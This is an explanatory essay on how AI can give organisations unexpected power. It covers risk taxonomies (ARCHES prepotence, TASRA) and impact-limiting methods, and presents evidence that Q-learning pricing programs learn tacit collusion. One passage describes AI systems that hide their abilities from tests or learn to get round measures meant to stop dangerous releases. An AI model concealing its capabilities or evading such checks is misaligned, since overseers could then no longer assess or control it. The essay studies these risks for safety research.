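# How machine intelligence can give human-machine systems unexpected power, and the risks to organisations and society

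## What power means for a system of people and machines

A human-machine system is a group of people and machines that act together towards some end, considered as one unit. A shop and its pricing software form such a system, and so do an AI company and the programs that write some of its code. When the machines improve, the system may gain abilities that the people in charge neither planned nor noticed. These abilities can hurt the organisation, for instance when its checks no longer cover what its software does, and can also hurt outsiders who have never dealt with the organisation.

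*A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) assumes that people and machines form a single social system, with contacts between people, between people and machines, and between machines. One reason to study them together is that a technology's effects also depend on who takes it up. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) observe that people adopt, resist and repurpose machines, often in ways far from what the designers had in mind. In one of their examples, companies built social media platforms for communication, and the platforms became infrastructure for political mobilisation. It would have been hard to predict this use by inspecting the software alone.

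### Operators, agents and power

Operators are the people who run a human-machine system and are responsible for what it does. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) distinguishes the responsibility of people who knowingly operate an AI system from that of people who authorise its use, such as owners, and that of people who design it. One person may do all of this in a small firm, but in a large firm the manager who relies on a system's permissions may have arrived after the engineer who wrote them left.

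An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as code, browsers or accounts. A language model on its own produces text. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an agent adds mechanisms for selecting and executing actions, and a deployed service adds infrastructure, permissions and people with duties. Memory and access to resources belong to this larger system, so nobody can infer them from how good the model is.

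Power is the ability to bring about effects in the world, including effects on what other people can do. It takes two forms, and it is possible to have one without the other. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) calls them power-to and power-over. Power-to is the capacity to take a broad range of actions. Power-over is, roughly, the ability to get someone to do what they would not otherwise do.

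Bales uses the distinction to take apart a tempting argument: whenever one party gains power, another loses it; AI systems will gain power; so people will lose it. The first premise holds for illegitimate power over others, which Bales calls domination, since domination always has a victim. It fails for power to. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich and so be able to do more, while her patients, now healthy, can do more as well. And the second premise, on the usual reasoning about why AI systems would seek power, concerns power to. The argument therefore changes the meaning of its main word halfway through. (Even power over others need not be domination. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains, with the players' consent and for their good.)

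One party's "power to" can still leave others worse off. Gaining it may deprive them of resources. A new mining technique may leave more ore for everybody, but where the easily acquired stock is limited, whatever one party takes is no longer available to others. Using it can also change the conditions under which others live, even if nobody is given an order, as when someone clears a forest or poisons a river. Bales doubts that AI systems will seek power insatiably, but these harms don't depend on their doing so, and a company that has bought better software can cause them just as well.

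He also notes that power over someone can exist as a mere ability, whether or not anybody exercises it. This can make it hard to detect, because an organisation may hold such power for a long time without any sign of it in its accounts or logs.

### From capability to power

A capability gain is an improvement in what an AI system can do, whether from training, better tools, more copies or more running time. On its own, it need not change anything outside the machine, because several steps lie between an ability and its effect. Sienicki and Sienicki write that a system may excel at mathematics or software engineering and have little influence beyond the setting in which people use it.

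First, the machine gains a new ability, or becomes reliable enough at an existing one to be worth using. Even moderate abilities can support effective action when a workflow combines several of them.

The system's power also depends on access, meaning the permissions, credentials, money and network connections that the machine can use. Two copies of the same model can carry very different risks if one runs in an isolated test environment and the other can spend from a bank account.

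Quantity can also add to a system's power. A company can run many copies of a program at once, faster than people work, and keep them running overnight. Memory and scheduled tasks let their effects accumulate. Bales also argues for taking AI power seriously partly because there will be many of these systems, and because people will have placed them inside economic and military institutions.

Finally, somebody or something has to act on the output. Even a program that only writes text has influence when people follow its recommendations. Yasseri and colleagues describe how machine output gains authority through delegation and organisational rules. A risk score, for example, gains authority when a rule obliges a clerk to refuse everyone who scores above 70.

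This last step can fail. Yasseri and colleagues recount a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well together by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Participants played against a human or a bot, and the researchers told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than humans at eliciting cooperation, but this advantage disappeared once participants learned that they faced a bot. The bots were just as capable as before, but people responded to them differently.

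A gain at one step can raise the power of the whole system without anyone deciding to raise it, because the other steps are usually already in place and stay there. When a manager gives software an account, that access covers whatever model runs behind the login, including later versions. A rule that tells staff to follow the software's output also still applies when the output changes. If the supplier releases a better model a year later, the system can become more powerful even though neither the supplier nor the manager decided to combine that model with the existing access and rule.

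This argument has a limit. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the potential of an autonomous system as an unspecified function of capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence. They decline to multiply these factors together or to assume that raising one always adds danger. That seems right, because an improvement matters most at the step that was holding the system back, and even a brilliant model can't affect anything without access.

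### An invented example

Suppose a manufacturer has a purchasing team of ten. Each member may place orders of up to $5,000 without a second signature, and places about 20 orders a day. A manager reads ten of the team's orders every afternoon. The firm then gives the team 1,000 AI agents, which have the same permissions and each place 200 orders a day. All the figures are made up.

| | Ten people | A thousand agents |
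|---|---|---|
| Orders per worker per day | 20 | 200 |
| Orders per day | 200 | 200,000 |
| Ceiling per order | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Most the team can commit in a day | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Share of orders the manager reads | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20,000 |

Nobody has broken or changed a rule. Besides the written $5,000 ceiling, the old arrangement had an unwritten limit, the length of a working day, which the agents removed. In practice the firm could not spend a billion dollars. If its credit line is $30 million, that becomes the binding limit, although someone in finance set it for other reasons.

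Now suppose the firm buys a component with total sales of $50 million a day. Ten people could buy at most 2% of that, but the agents can buy 60%, which may leave too little for other manufacturers. The firm's purchases would then cause losses for people it never meant to affect, by the first of the routes that Bales describes. A misplaced decimal point in a demand forecast that all the agents use would be enough to cause this, even if no agent had a hidden purpose.

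### Unexpected by whom, and whose power?

"Unexpected" has three meanings here, which the example illustrates. The purchasing managers wanted quicker ordering and did not intend to dominate a market. They may also not know that they could dominate it, because nobody has had a reason to do the simple calculation. Outsiders (the suppliers, the rival manufacturers and the regulator) may not know either.

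These can occur separately. An analyst at the firm might do the sum and report it, in which case the power is known but still not intended. The firm might instead plan the whole thing, know what it has, and surprise only its rivals. That power is not unexpected in the strict sense, which covers only power that the operators did not intend or did not know of. The ignorance of outsiders is still worth recording separately, partly because outsiders need someone to tell them what the system can do, while operators who do not know need to measure it.

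Scholars disagree about how far operators could know in advance what a system will do. List quotes Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that the operator of a learning machine is in principle unable to predict its behaviour and so cannot bear responsibility for it. List accepts that complexity and autonomy bring some unpredictability, but denies that this alone absolves anyone. The purchasing example, though simple, supports List's view. It may be impossible to predict each agent's next order, but an operator can calculate the most that a thousand agents can spend with one multiplication.

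A rough test of who holds the power is who could direct it or stop it. The machine holds it if it could keep producing the effect against its operators' wishes. The extreme case is prepotent AI, which humanity could not stop and whose deployment would change the world at least as much as humanity has. The operators hold the power if they can direct it and switch it off. In the purchasing firm, before anyone does the sum, neither description fits well. The agents would stop if the director revoked their logins, but the director does not know there is any power to direct. The ability lies in the combination of permissions, budget and software, so it makes sense to say that the organisation has it. Something similar can happen to a whole society, as in gradual disempowerment, where people slowly lose influence as institutions hand their work to machines.

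### Organisations as agents

Some researchers go beyond the fairly harmless claim that organisations have power and say that organisations also act. Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, argued that a corporation solves problems and decides how best to achieve its goals, so it counts as an intelligent agent under the definition in a leading AI textbook. For List, an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on its environment on the basis of both. He argues that firms, courts and states can meet these conditions. He also argues that our best theories in economics and international relations cannot explain such bodies without treating them as agents, which gives us a provisional reason to think that they are. He regards group agents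 as a special case of AI, running on social instead of electronic hardware, and expects new technology to blur the boundary between the two.

The strongest evidence for a separate group agent comes from voting, because a group can reach a position that most of its members reject. For example, a board of three might agree to launch a product only if it is both safe and profitable. Anna thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is safe but unprofitable, and Carla thinks it is profitable but unsafe. Two of the three therefore think the product is safe, and two think it is profitable. If the board votes on each question separately and launches the product when both pass, it will launch a product that two of its three directors oppose.

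Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency*, objects that this stretches the word. Members who care about the outcome will vote strategically. Ben can say that the product is unsafe, though he doesn't believe it. He and Carla then outvote Anna on safety, and the board rejects the launch. The company has officially concluded that the product is unsafe, although most of its directors think otherwise. If they are right, the company has a false belief that Ben's motives explain but that studying the company as a rational agent would not have predicted. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes a milder view, in which groups have intentions only in an as-if sense, either by analogy with people or because the law attributes intentions to them.

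There are also limits to what organisations can do. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* says they have superhuman ability on cognitive tasks that divide well among large numbers of paid people, but at most high-human ability on other tasks. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* likewise applies the label "superintelligent" to them only in a limited sense. The thousand agents made such a difference because ordering parts divides well among many workers; negotiating one difficult contract probably would not divide as well.

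Philosophers have only begun to ask how this applies to groups with AI members. In the first talk at the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's 2025 conference, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, David Storrs-Fox asked whether a mixed human-AI group can be blameworthy. We can study a system's power without answering that question, because power concerns what the system can bring about, and it can bring things about whether or not it has beliefs. Moen's objection still has a practical lesson, which is that an explanation of what an organisation did should consider what its members stood to gain.

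### Five questions for a case

1. What did the operators intend? Without an answer, one cannot tell an unintended power from a planned one that came as a surprise to everybody else.
2. What changed in the machine? It may be a better model, but it may also be a new tool, a wider permission or simply more copies.
3. What could the whole system then do? This concerns ability, and so includes what the system could have done and did not do.
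4. Who noticed, and when? Operators, outsiders and the people affected may find out months apart, or never.
5. What limited it? Some limits are safeguards that somebody designed for the purpose. Others, like the credit line in the purchasing example, hold by luck, and may disappear when someone changes them for an unrelated reason.

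## Two taxonomies of AI risk that cover unrecognised power

Two classifications of AI risk have a separate category for unrecognised power. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, co-wrote both. One covers only human extinction and the other covers any society-scale harm, so they differ greatly in how much unrecognised power counts as a risk.

### Prepotent AI

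Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, ask how people could come to deploy an AI technology that humanity would not survive. They write for AI researchers who already take this possibility seriously and do not argue that it is likely. Most of their report describes 29 technical research directions that might help. Since nobody knows what form AI will take, they define prepotence, the property that worries them, by what a technology would do to the world.

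An AI system is prepotent if its deployment would transform humanity's habitat in a way that meets two conditions:

- The effects would be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- No group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if all of them suddenly agreed that they should. Merely steering the change in another direction doesn't count as stopping it.

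Critch and Krueger use "system" to mean any collection of automated decision-making units, which may compete with each other and come from different makers. A whole economy of machines can therefore be prepotent even if no single machine in it is.

A prepotent system also doesn't need to be cleverer than people at everything. ARCHES lists three abilities that might each be enough: doing science and engineering better than the world's experts combined, copying itself and using up resources faster than people can respond, and persuading nations to give up control. Similarly, a virus can kill a large animal without being more intelligent, because it only has to get past the immune system. CHAI's announcement, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020), describes prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and likely to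 come earlier.

### From unrecognised to misaligned

Aligning an AI system means making it behave well according to the values of some person, institution or larger group. Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system misaligned if its deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species could not survive. This sets a low standard for alignment, since a system that left people alive but miserable would meet it.

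They expect failure because of what they call the Human Fragility Argument. People need a narrow range of temperature, air pressure and radiation, as well as oxygen, water and complicated food, while machines can already work under the ocean and on Mars. A prepotent system changes the Earth globally and nobody can stop it, so over time it is likely to push at least one of these conditions beyond what people can survive, unless somebody has taken care beforehand to prevent this. Any particular route to extinction may be improbable, but there are many of them.

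Developers who do not recognise that their system is prepotent plan their safety work for a weaker one, so that work rests on false assumptions. Critch and Krueger conclude that unrecognised prepotence makes unrecognised misalignment more likely.

The argument is weaker where the authors compare an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable, because developers do not pick systems at random. They keep those that people find useful and discard many that misbehave. The authors accept that the odds depend on how much effort goes into safety, but leave open how much would be enough. Some precautions designed for a weak system might also work for a strong one, but a team that does not know what its system can do has no reason to assume they will.

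### Type 1b and its neighbours

Critch and Krueger classify the ways of deploying a misaligned prepotent system by asking a series of questions about its developers. They assign each case to the first type that fits.

- Type 1a, uncoordinated development: no single team was mainly responsible for the technology.
- Type 1b, unrecognised prepotence: one team was responsible and did not recognise that the technology was prepotent or would become so.
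- Type 1c, unrecognised misalignment: the team knew about the power but wrongly thought the system safe.
- Type 1d, involuntary deployment: the team knew about both, and the deployment happened against its wishes, for example through an accident or a theft.
- Type 1e, voluntary deployment: the team allowed it, out of indifference, malice or confusion.

Four social conditions make these more likely: races between developers, the economic displacement of people by machines, a decline in people's physical and mental abilities, and public discussion too poor to deal with the danger. A race, for instance, gives each team a reason to move resources from safety to capability, which makes it easier to miss how powerful a system has become.

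Type 1b has two sub-cases. In one, developers deploy a system that is not prepotent and are surprised when it later becomes so. They may miss the change because they have too little information about how the system relates to the world after its release, because they don't pay enough attention to the information they have, or because they study it and still can't deduce that the system will become prepotent. The purchasing firm with its thousand agents could fail in the same ways on a smaller scale. The firm might not add up the day's orders, it might produce a weekly total that nobody reads, or a manager might read the total without realising how buying 60% of a component affects the rest of the market.

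In the other sub-case, the system is already prepotent when it is deployed, but its developers don't realise this, perhaps because they never tried to assess it or because they assessed it wrongly. Critch and Krueger pay particular attention to systems whose behaviour hides what they can do. A system can do this without intending to. If a company discards every version that shows an alarming ability in testing, the remaining versions will include any whose alarming abilities the tests missed. A system that can plan might also learn, in pursuit of its assigned goal, to get round the measures meant to prevent the release of dangerous systems.

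These sub-cases call for different precautions. Better testing before release would help with a system that is already powerful, but much less with one that gains its power later from new tools, more copies or somebody else's software. Only monitoring in use could reveal that later gain. Critch and Krueger count the moment a running system becomes prepotent as a deployment event, because people lose control from then on, just as if they had released a prepotent system that day. A company that makes safety decisions only at release would miss such an event.

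### TASRA's six types

In *TASRA*, a "taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI", Critch and Russell (2023) widen the subject from extinction to harms across a society. They use fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering. An engineer starts with the failure to be avoided and divides it using questions whose possible answers cover every case, so the ends of the branches together cover every way of failing.

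The paper classifies harms by whose actions led to them, whether these people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. It uses accountability because this is relevant to where to look for new risks and whom a policy should address. As the paper points out, it is easy to make a taxonomy that covers everything. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would do so, but we would learn nothing from it.

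| Type | Who made the technology, and what they expected or intended | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group is mainly accountable | Trading programs from many firms set off a crash |
| 2. "Bigger than expected" | One group, which expected no major impact | A chatbot's advice changes the career choices of a generation |
| 3. "Worse than expected" | One group, which expected a major impact but no substantial risk | An email assistant learns to make its users anxious |
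| 4. Willful indifference | One group, which foresaw harm and went ahead without intending it | A company carries on with a profitable product after staff complain |
| 5. Criminal weaponization | Non-state actors who intended harm | Somebody fits explosives to delivery drones |
| 6. State weaponization | State actors who intended harm | An army uses drones for mass killing |

Unexpected power appears mainly in the first two rows. The example of diffuse responsibility is a real event, the "flash crash" of 2010, in which stock-trading algorithms from several companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage. None of those companies could have produced the crash alone, so one could not have expected any operator to warn of it.

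Critch and Russell also tell a longer, fictional story of this type, called the Production Web. Companies adopt software that automates management. The fastest companies prefer to trade with others that are equally fast, until automated firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply one another with no people involved. Auditors cannot follow what the firms are doing, and even the boards are unsure whether the firms still serve anybody. By the time people agree that the web is harming them, they depend on it for their basic needs.

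Type 2 resembles unrecognised prepotence in that the makers misjudge how much their technology will do, while type 3 resembles unrecognised misalignment in that they misjudge whether it will do good.

### The advice bot

Critch and Russell illustrate "bigger than expected" impacts with the Indulging Advice Bot. A team builds a chatbot to help people talk about stress and tests it for six months. Users say they benefit a lot and almost never regret using it. The team then releases an open-source version online that anybody can download and run for free, even offline.

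Far more people use the bot than the team expected, and eventually over half of all people aged 20 to 30 use it regularly. It often advises them to get some distance from whatever is causing their stress. Many begin to think about leaving a job or a college course. This would ordinarily be a passing thought, but their friends have had the same advice from the bot and are also considering it, so leaving feels socially acceptable. Whole groups of friends leave together, which harms education and raises unemployment.

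The model could have caused this harm without improving after the test. More copies were running, it had a different set of users, and the groups of friends then amplified its advice. The test could not have measured this amplification because the team had not recruited groups of friends.

Even without the friends, a test can easily miss an effect of this kind. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bot raises each user's chance of quitting a job in a given year by one percentage point. Among 1,000 testers, that would mean about five extra resignations in six months, too few to distinguish from ordinary turnover. Among 20 million users, it would mean 200,000 a year. The calculation is as simple as the purchasing firm's, but the firm's managers could find the number they needed, the $5,000 limit, in their own rules. No document sets a limit on how far a chatbot can influence its users, so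 somebody has to measure that influence.

### Systems that limit their own impact

Critch and Russell see a role for professional standards here, but they also propose a technical remedy. AI systems should be able to predict whether an action will have a high or low impact, and avoid having more impact than their makers intended, especially outside the field they were trained for. The makers could choose features of society to protect, such as the employment rate, and have the system rule out actions that would significantly affect them.

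A system could do this by using an internal model of the world to estimate the impact of each action before choosing one. Alternatively, a trusted outside source could measure the impact and send the system a signal, from which it would learn what to avoid, much as people learn to respect a neighbour's boundaries without hearing the reasons. The authors expect both approaches to be hard. Doctors, lawyers and therapists train for years to learn what they may and may not influence, which also requires some knowledge of the world outside their profession.

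The remedy also requires a definition of impact, and researchers have proposed several. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces how these developed. Early measures penalised large or irreversible changes to the environment. Relative reachability penalises actions after which the agent can no longer get to desirable states. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2020, works with a set of auxiliary goals that are different from the agent's task. In simplified form, the agent chooses the action with the highest score:

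score = reward for the task − λ × average change in the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals

The change is relative to doing nothing, and the number λ sets how cautious the agent is. The idea is that an action that greatly affects many goals probably also greatly affects whatever people really care about.

This probably would not have stopped the advice bot. A user's resignation doesn't change the bot's ability to achieve most goals it might be given, so the penalty stays close to zero. A designer could add a goal that concerns employment, but would first have to suspect that employment was at risk. Measuring unemployment directly has other problems, because the figure changes for many reasons besides chatbots and one conversation has no visible effect on it. It is also unclear what it means for a system to cause an outcome. Critch and Krueger raise the case in which one system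 builds another that does damage, and leave open whether the first system caused that damage.

For the problem of numbers, Critch and Russell propose scope sensitivity, which means that a system should behave more cautiously the more copies of it are running. If a bot persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park, that person enjoys a quiet walk, but if a million copies persuade a million people, the park is unbearably crowded. Each copy needs an estimate of how many others there are, and the copies need a way to communicate, perhaps through human overseers. The advice bot in Critch and Russell's own story runs offline on people's computers, so it would have no way to get that estimate. Scope sensitivity could work for a service that one company runs centrally, but open-source software would need some other safeguard, such as a limit on how it is released.

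In 2023 Critch and Russell called the existing methods preliminary and noted that nobody had applied them to natural language systems. Progress since then has been partial. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* extends attainable utility preservation by allowing other ways of scoring an action and adjusting λ while the agent runs, which gives a formal guarantee on how often the agent violates its limit. This is an improvement, but the guarantee is only as good as the score it uses. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), existing measures are hard to apply to advanced agents because they require observing the state of the environment, and such agents can work in open-ended settings that nobody can observe completely. The paper proposes regulating agents according to how autonomously they operate, which avoids the need to define impact.

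### Smaller surprises

Prepotence is an extreme threshold that very few surprises will reach. Critch and Krueger deliberately leave out catastrophes short of extinction and invite readers to judge which of their arguments also apply to these lesser catastrophes.

Much of type 1b carries over to firms. With a firm's managers in place of humanity and a market in place of the Earth, we can still ask whether the power came before or after deployment, and whether the managers lacked information, attention or understanding. The Human Fragility Argument does not carry over, because most ways of disrupting a market do not kill people. We can still make the weaker claim that safeguards built for a less powerful system may be too weak for the one the firm actually has, as with the purchasing manager who reads ten orders a day.

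The second condition of prepotence causes more trouble, because a system counts as unstoppable only if people could not stop it even when they all agreed. In organisations and societies, people mostly fail to stop things because they do not agree. Critch and Russell give the fossil fuel industry as an example of something that people built and now find very difficult to shut down or even regulate. Yet humanity could stop that industry tomorrow if everyone agreed, so it would not count as unstoppable. Critch and Krueger describe AI that leads to extinction although people could have prevented it at every point, but they set this case aside as outside their focus. Anyone using their scheme for ordinary organisations should include such cases, and ask who would stop a system as well as who could.

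TASRA covers smaller surprises better, since it isn't limited to risks that are unstoppable or could cause extinction. But its threshold is still harm to a society, so it excludes a firm that ruins only itself. It also relies on what a technology's creators expected, although the people who give the technology power are often its customers. The maker of the purchasing software might know nothing about the budget and permissions that its client combined with the software.

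### Could the developers have known?

An organisation can correct two of the three causes of missed prepotence after deployment, too little information and too little attention, by monitoring the system and assigning staff to read the results. For example, the advice bot's makers could have tested it with groups of friends if they had thought of it. The third cause is that even attentive people may be unable to work out what will happen. To address this, Critch and Krueger call for a rigorous scientific theory of when a system is or may become prepotent. Such a theory would also have to allow for systems that hide their abilities.

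Sometimes no single team has all the relevant facts. In one example of uncoordinated development, Group A runs a powerful system that lacks a key ability. Group B then publishes an algorithm, and Group A's system gains the ability by learning about it. Each group may have assessed its own product correctly. Critch and Krueger therefore want assessments of publicly available algorithms and hardware to consider what people could build by combining them. Someone outside both groups would need to do these assessments.

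Both classifications depend on what "the developers" or "the creators" expected, but people in the same company may expect different things. In Critch and Russell's story about willful indifference, some employees of a firm called X-corp worry that its automated product tests harm users, while the firm finds no convenient moment to change a profitable strategy. An outside audit is inconclusive because nobody can interpret the testing system. Whether X-corp expected harm depends on whom one asks. An investigator would need to find out who in the company knew, and whether that person could do anything about it, to place a real case in the taxonomy.

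### Criticism and later use

Researchers still cite TASRA, mostly as one scheme among many. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) reports dozens of AI risk taxonomies. The largest collection, the MIT AI Risk Repository, draws on 74 frameworks and sorts the causes of risk by entity (human or AI), intent and timing (before or after deployment). Timing corresponds roughly to the two sub-cases of unrecognised prepotence. But sorting by intent alone would class both the advice bot and the anxiety-inducing email assistant as unintentional, losing the distinction between misjudging how much a system will do and misjudging whether it will do good.

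Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists TASRA's six types and finds the categories in this literature "fairly subjective". Chin instead describes each risk by seven attributes, including intent, competency and reach, and models the path by which it leads to harm, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The criticism is partly fair. Critch and Russell acknowledge that many exhaustive taxonomies are possible, and defend theirs as useful.

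Evidence of usefulness is harder to find. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, cite TASRA for its use of fault trees to explore accountability. They discuss it under risk identification, which they separate from analysing how likely and how severe the risks are. They also say that current approaches to AI risk assessment often remain theoretical and lack thorough testing in different kinds of organisation. TASRA's case for type 2 rests on two invented stories, which can show that a mechanism is conceivable but not how often it occurs.

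Critch has since classified risks by intent instead of by what the developers knew. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only events that kill all or almost all people, and groups them by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether that was a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. In its story of unintentional extinction, robots gradually take over most work, gain legal rights and come to outnumber people as consumers and voters, and machine infrastructure replaces farmland because it is more profitable. This can happen without anyone overlooking a hidden ability. People see what is going on and protest, but by then they have too little economic and political power to change it.

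## Pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high

The advice bot and the Production Web are invented examples. Pricing software is better evidence of unexpected power, because economists have studied it in simulated markets and measured its effect in a real one.

The concern is collusion, in which rival sellers keep prices high together instead of competing for customers. Sellers can collude by agreeing on a price, which is illegal in most countries. They can also collude tacitly, with each keeping its price high because it expects the others to retaliate against a cut. Competition authorities mostly pursue explicit agreements, partly because they regard tacit collusion as extremely difficult for people. A firm that buys pricing software may only want to set good prices faster than its staff can. But if two firms' programs can arrive at tacit collusion on their own, the firms gain power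 over their customers without anyone having programmed the software to collude.

### How Q-learning works

Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can meet and a column for every action it can take. Each cell holds a number, Q, which estimates the total profit, now and later, from taking that action in that situation. A pricing program repeats four steps:

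1. It finds the row for the current situation, for example the prices that both sellers charged last time.
2. It usually picks the price with the highest Q in that row, but sometimes picks one at random, to learn about prices it would otherwise never try.
3. It observes its profit and the new situation.
4. It corrects the cell it has just used and leaves the rest of the table alone.

The correction follows this rule:

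new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets. The discount factor δ sets how much future profit counts compared with profit today. Suppose, with invented values, that a cell holds 6.00, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. The program charges the price in that cell, earns 0.30, and arrives in a situation whose best cell holds 6.40. The cell's new value is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 6.40), or about 6.06.

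Competitors affect the rule only through their prices, which influence the program's profit and form part of the next situation. The program can learn about retaliation from this alone. If a price cut tends to lead to situations in which the rival has also cut its price, those situations have low Q values, and the rule passes these low values back to the cell for the original cut.

### Two programs in a simulated market

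In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues gave each of two simulated firms a Q-learning program to set its prices. The firms had the same costs and sold similar products, and customers tended to prefer the cheaper one. Each program could choose among 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. It stored only the last pair of prices, which made 225 possible situations, and it had to learn the value of each of the 15 prices in every situation, or 3,375 values in all. The programs could not communicate and had no prior information about the market.

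The two programs chose prices at random at first, then experimented less and less. A session ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. The economists ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning rate and amount of experimentation.

They measured the outcome with an index, the profit gain:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

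Competitive profit is what each firm earns when both choose their best price for a single encounter, given the other's price. Monopoly profit is what each earns when they set prices to maximise their joint profit, as a single owner would. The index is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion.

In the baseline market, the demand formula gives each firm a profit of about 0.223 per period under competition and about 0.337 under monopoly, a gap of 0.114. In the combination of settings that the economists examined most closely, the average profit gain was 0.849, or 84.9% of that gap. Each firm therefore earned about 0.223 + 0.849 × 0.114 = 0.320, over 40% more than under competition. Across all the settings, the average gain lay between 70% and 90%.

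To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues waited until a session had settled, forced one program to cut its price for a single period, and then let both continue as they had learned to. In sessions where both had settled on a price of 1.78, the other program punished the cut by lowering its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. The two then raised their prices step by step, and in most cases the punishment ended after five to seven periods. The forced cuts reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3 to 4% on average, and over 95% of them failed to increase it.

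The program that had been forced to cut its price also kept it low in the next period, even though its rival's last price had been high. This makes sense only if the program had learned to anticipate the punishment. After small cuts, both programs went on to charge even less than the forced price, which they would not have done if they were simply drifting back to their usual prices.

### Collusion or failed learning?

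High prices can also come from programs that have not learned properly. Two such programs might fail to find a profitable price cut, and a firm would soon replace them. Simulations have produced high prices in this way. Waltman and Kaymak found in 2008 that Q-learning programs restricted output, which raises prices, but restricted it even more when they had no memory and so could not punish each other.

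Calvano and colleagues therefore tested their programs under conditions where collusion cannot work. Programs without memory made only modest gains. When the programs gave little weight to future profit (δ = 0.35), the gain fell from over 80% to 16%, and up to 12 of those 16 points could come from the spacing of the 15 prices alone. So the same method learned, more or less, to compete when competing was the only rational strategy.

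The researchers also calculated the best possible response to each program's final strategy. In about half of the sessions, both programs were already playing their best response to each other. On average, a program lost only 0.2% of its profit by not playing its best response.

This is strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude in that market. But they very rarely learned the best response to every possible situation, including those that never came up once prices had settled. The gain also rose slightly again when δ fell below 0.35, which the economists attributed to poorer learning. Failed learning can therefore raise prices a little, but it does not explain the punishments.

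### How much depends on the design

A simulation involves many choices, and a different market might have produced competition. Calvano and colleagues changed one feature at a time:

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Baseline, two firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms, one with a quarter of the other's costs | 71% |
| Demand that varies at random | 70–80% |
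| A firm that enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |

Collusion weakened under each of these changes but never disappeared. Real markets differ from the baseline in several ways at once, but the economists acknowledge that they did not test the changes in combination. They also left open whether different kinds of program can collude as easily as two of the same kind.

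When the economists paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered as the new pairs adapted to each other. Each pair had developed its own way of coordinating. The power to keep prices high therefore came from the interaction between the two programs, and an engineer who examined only one firm's program could easily miss it. *A new sociology of humans and machines* treats such interactions between machines as part of the social system.

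### The problem of slow learning

The programs took a very long time to learn. With mid-range settings, a session took 850,000 periods on average. If a period lasted five minutes, that would be about eight years, during which the firm would charge many random prices. Critics also doubt that firms would use software that competitors can exploit while it learns.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms can train software in a simulation before they use it. In their own test, most of the coordination vanished when trained programs were paired with new partners, which limits how far such training would help. But the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original time. They also expected more advanced methods to learn faster, because Q-learning corrects only one cell at a time.

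None of this establishes that firms' real software colludes. For that, somebody had to look at a market in which firms used it.

### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. According to its developers, it learns from past prices, sales and costs, and most customers let it run without human intervention. Many German stations adopted software from a2i Systems (Harrington, 2024). Because Germany makes petrol prices public, researchers could follow individual stations, and the software can monitor competing stations' prices perfectly.

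Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these prices to study what happened to margins, the difference between a station's selling price and its costs. Two of the economists, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in an earlier summary of the work, also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

The researchers first had to work out which stations used the software, because the stations did not disclose it. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to changes in the oil price and in the local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if its sharpest changes in at least two of these four measures fell within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes happened in the summer of 2017, when the software was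 coming onto the market. Some of these stations may have changed their pricing for another reason, but the timing makes the method fairly convincing.

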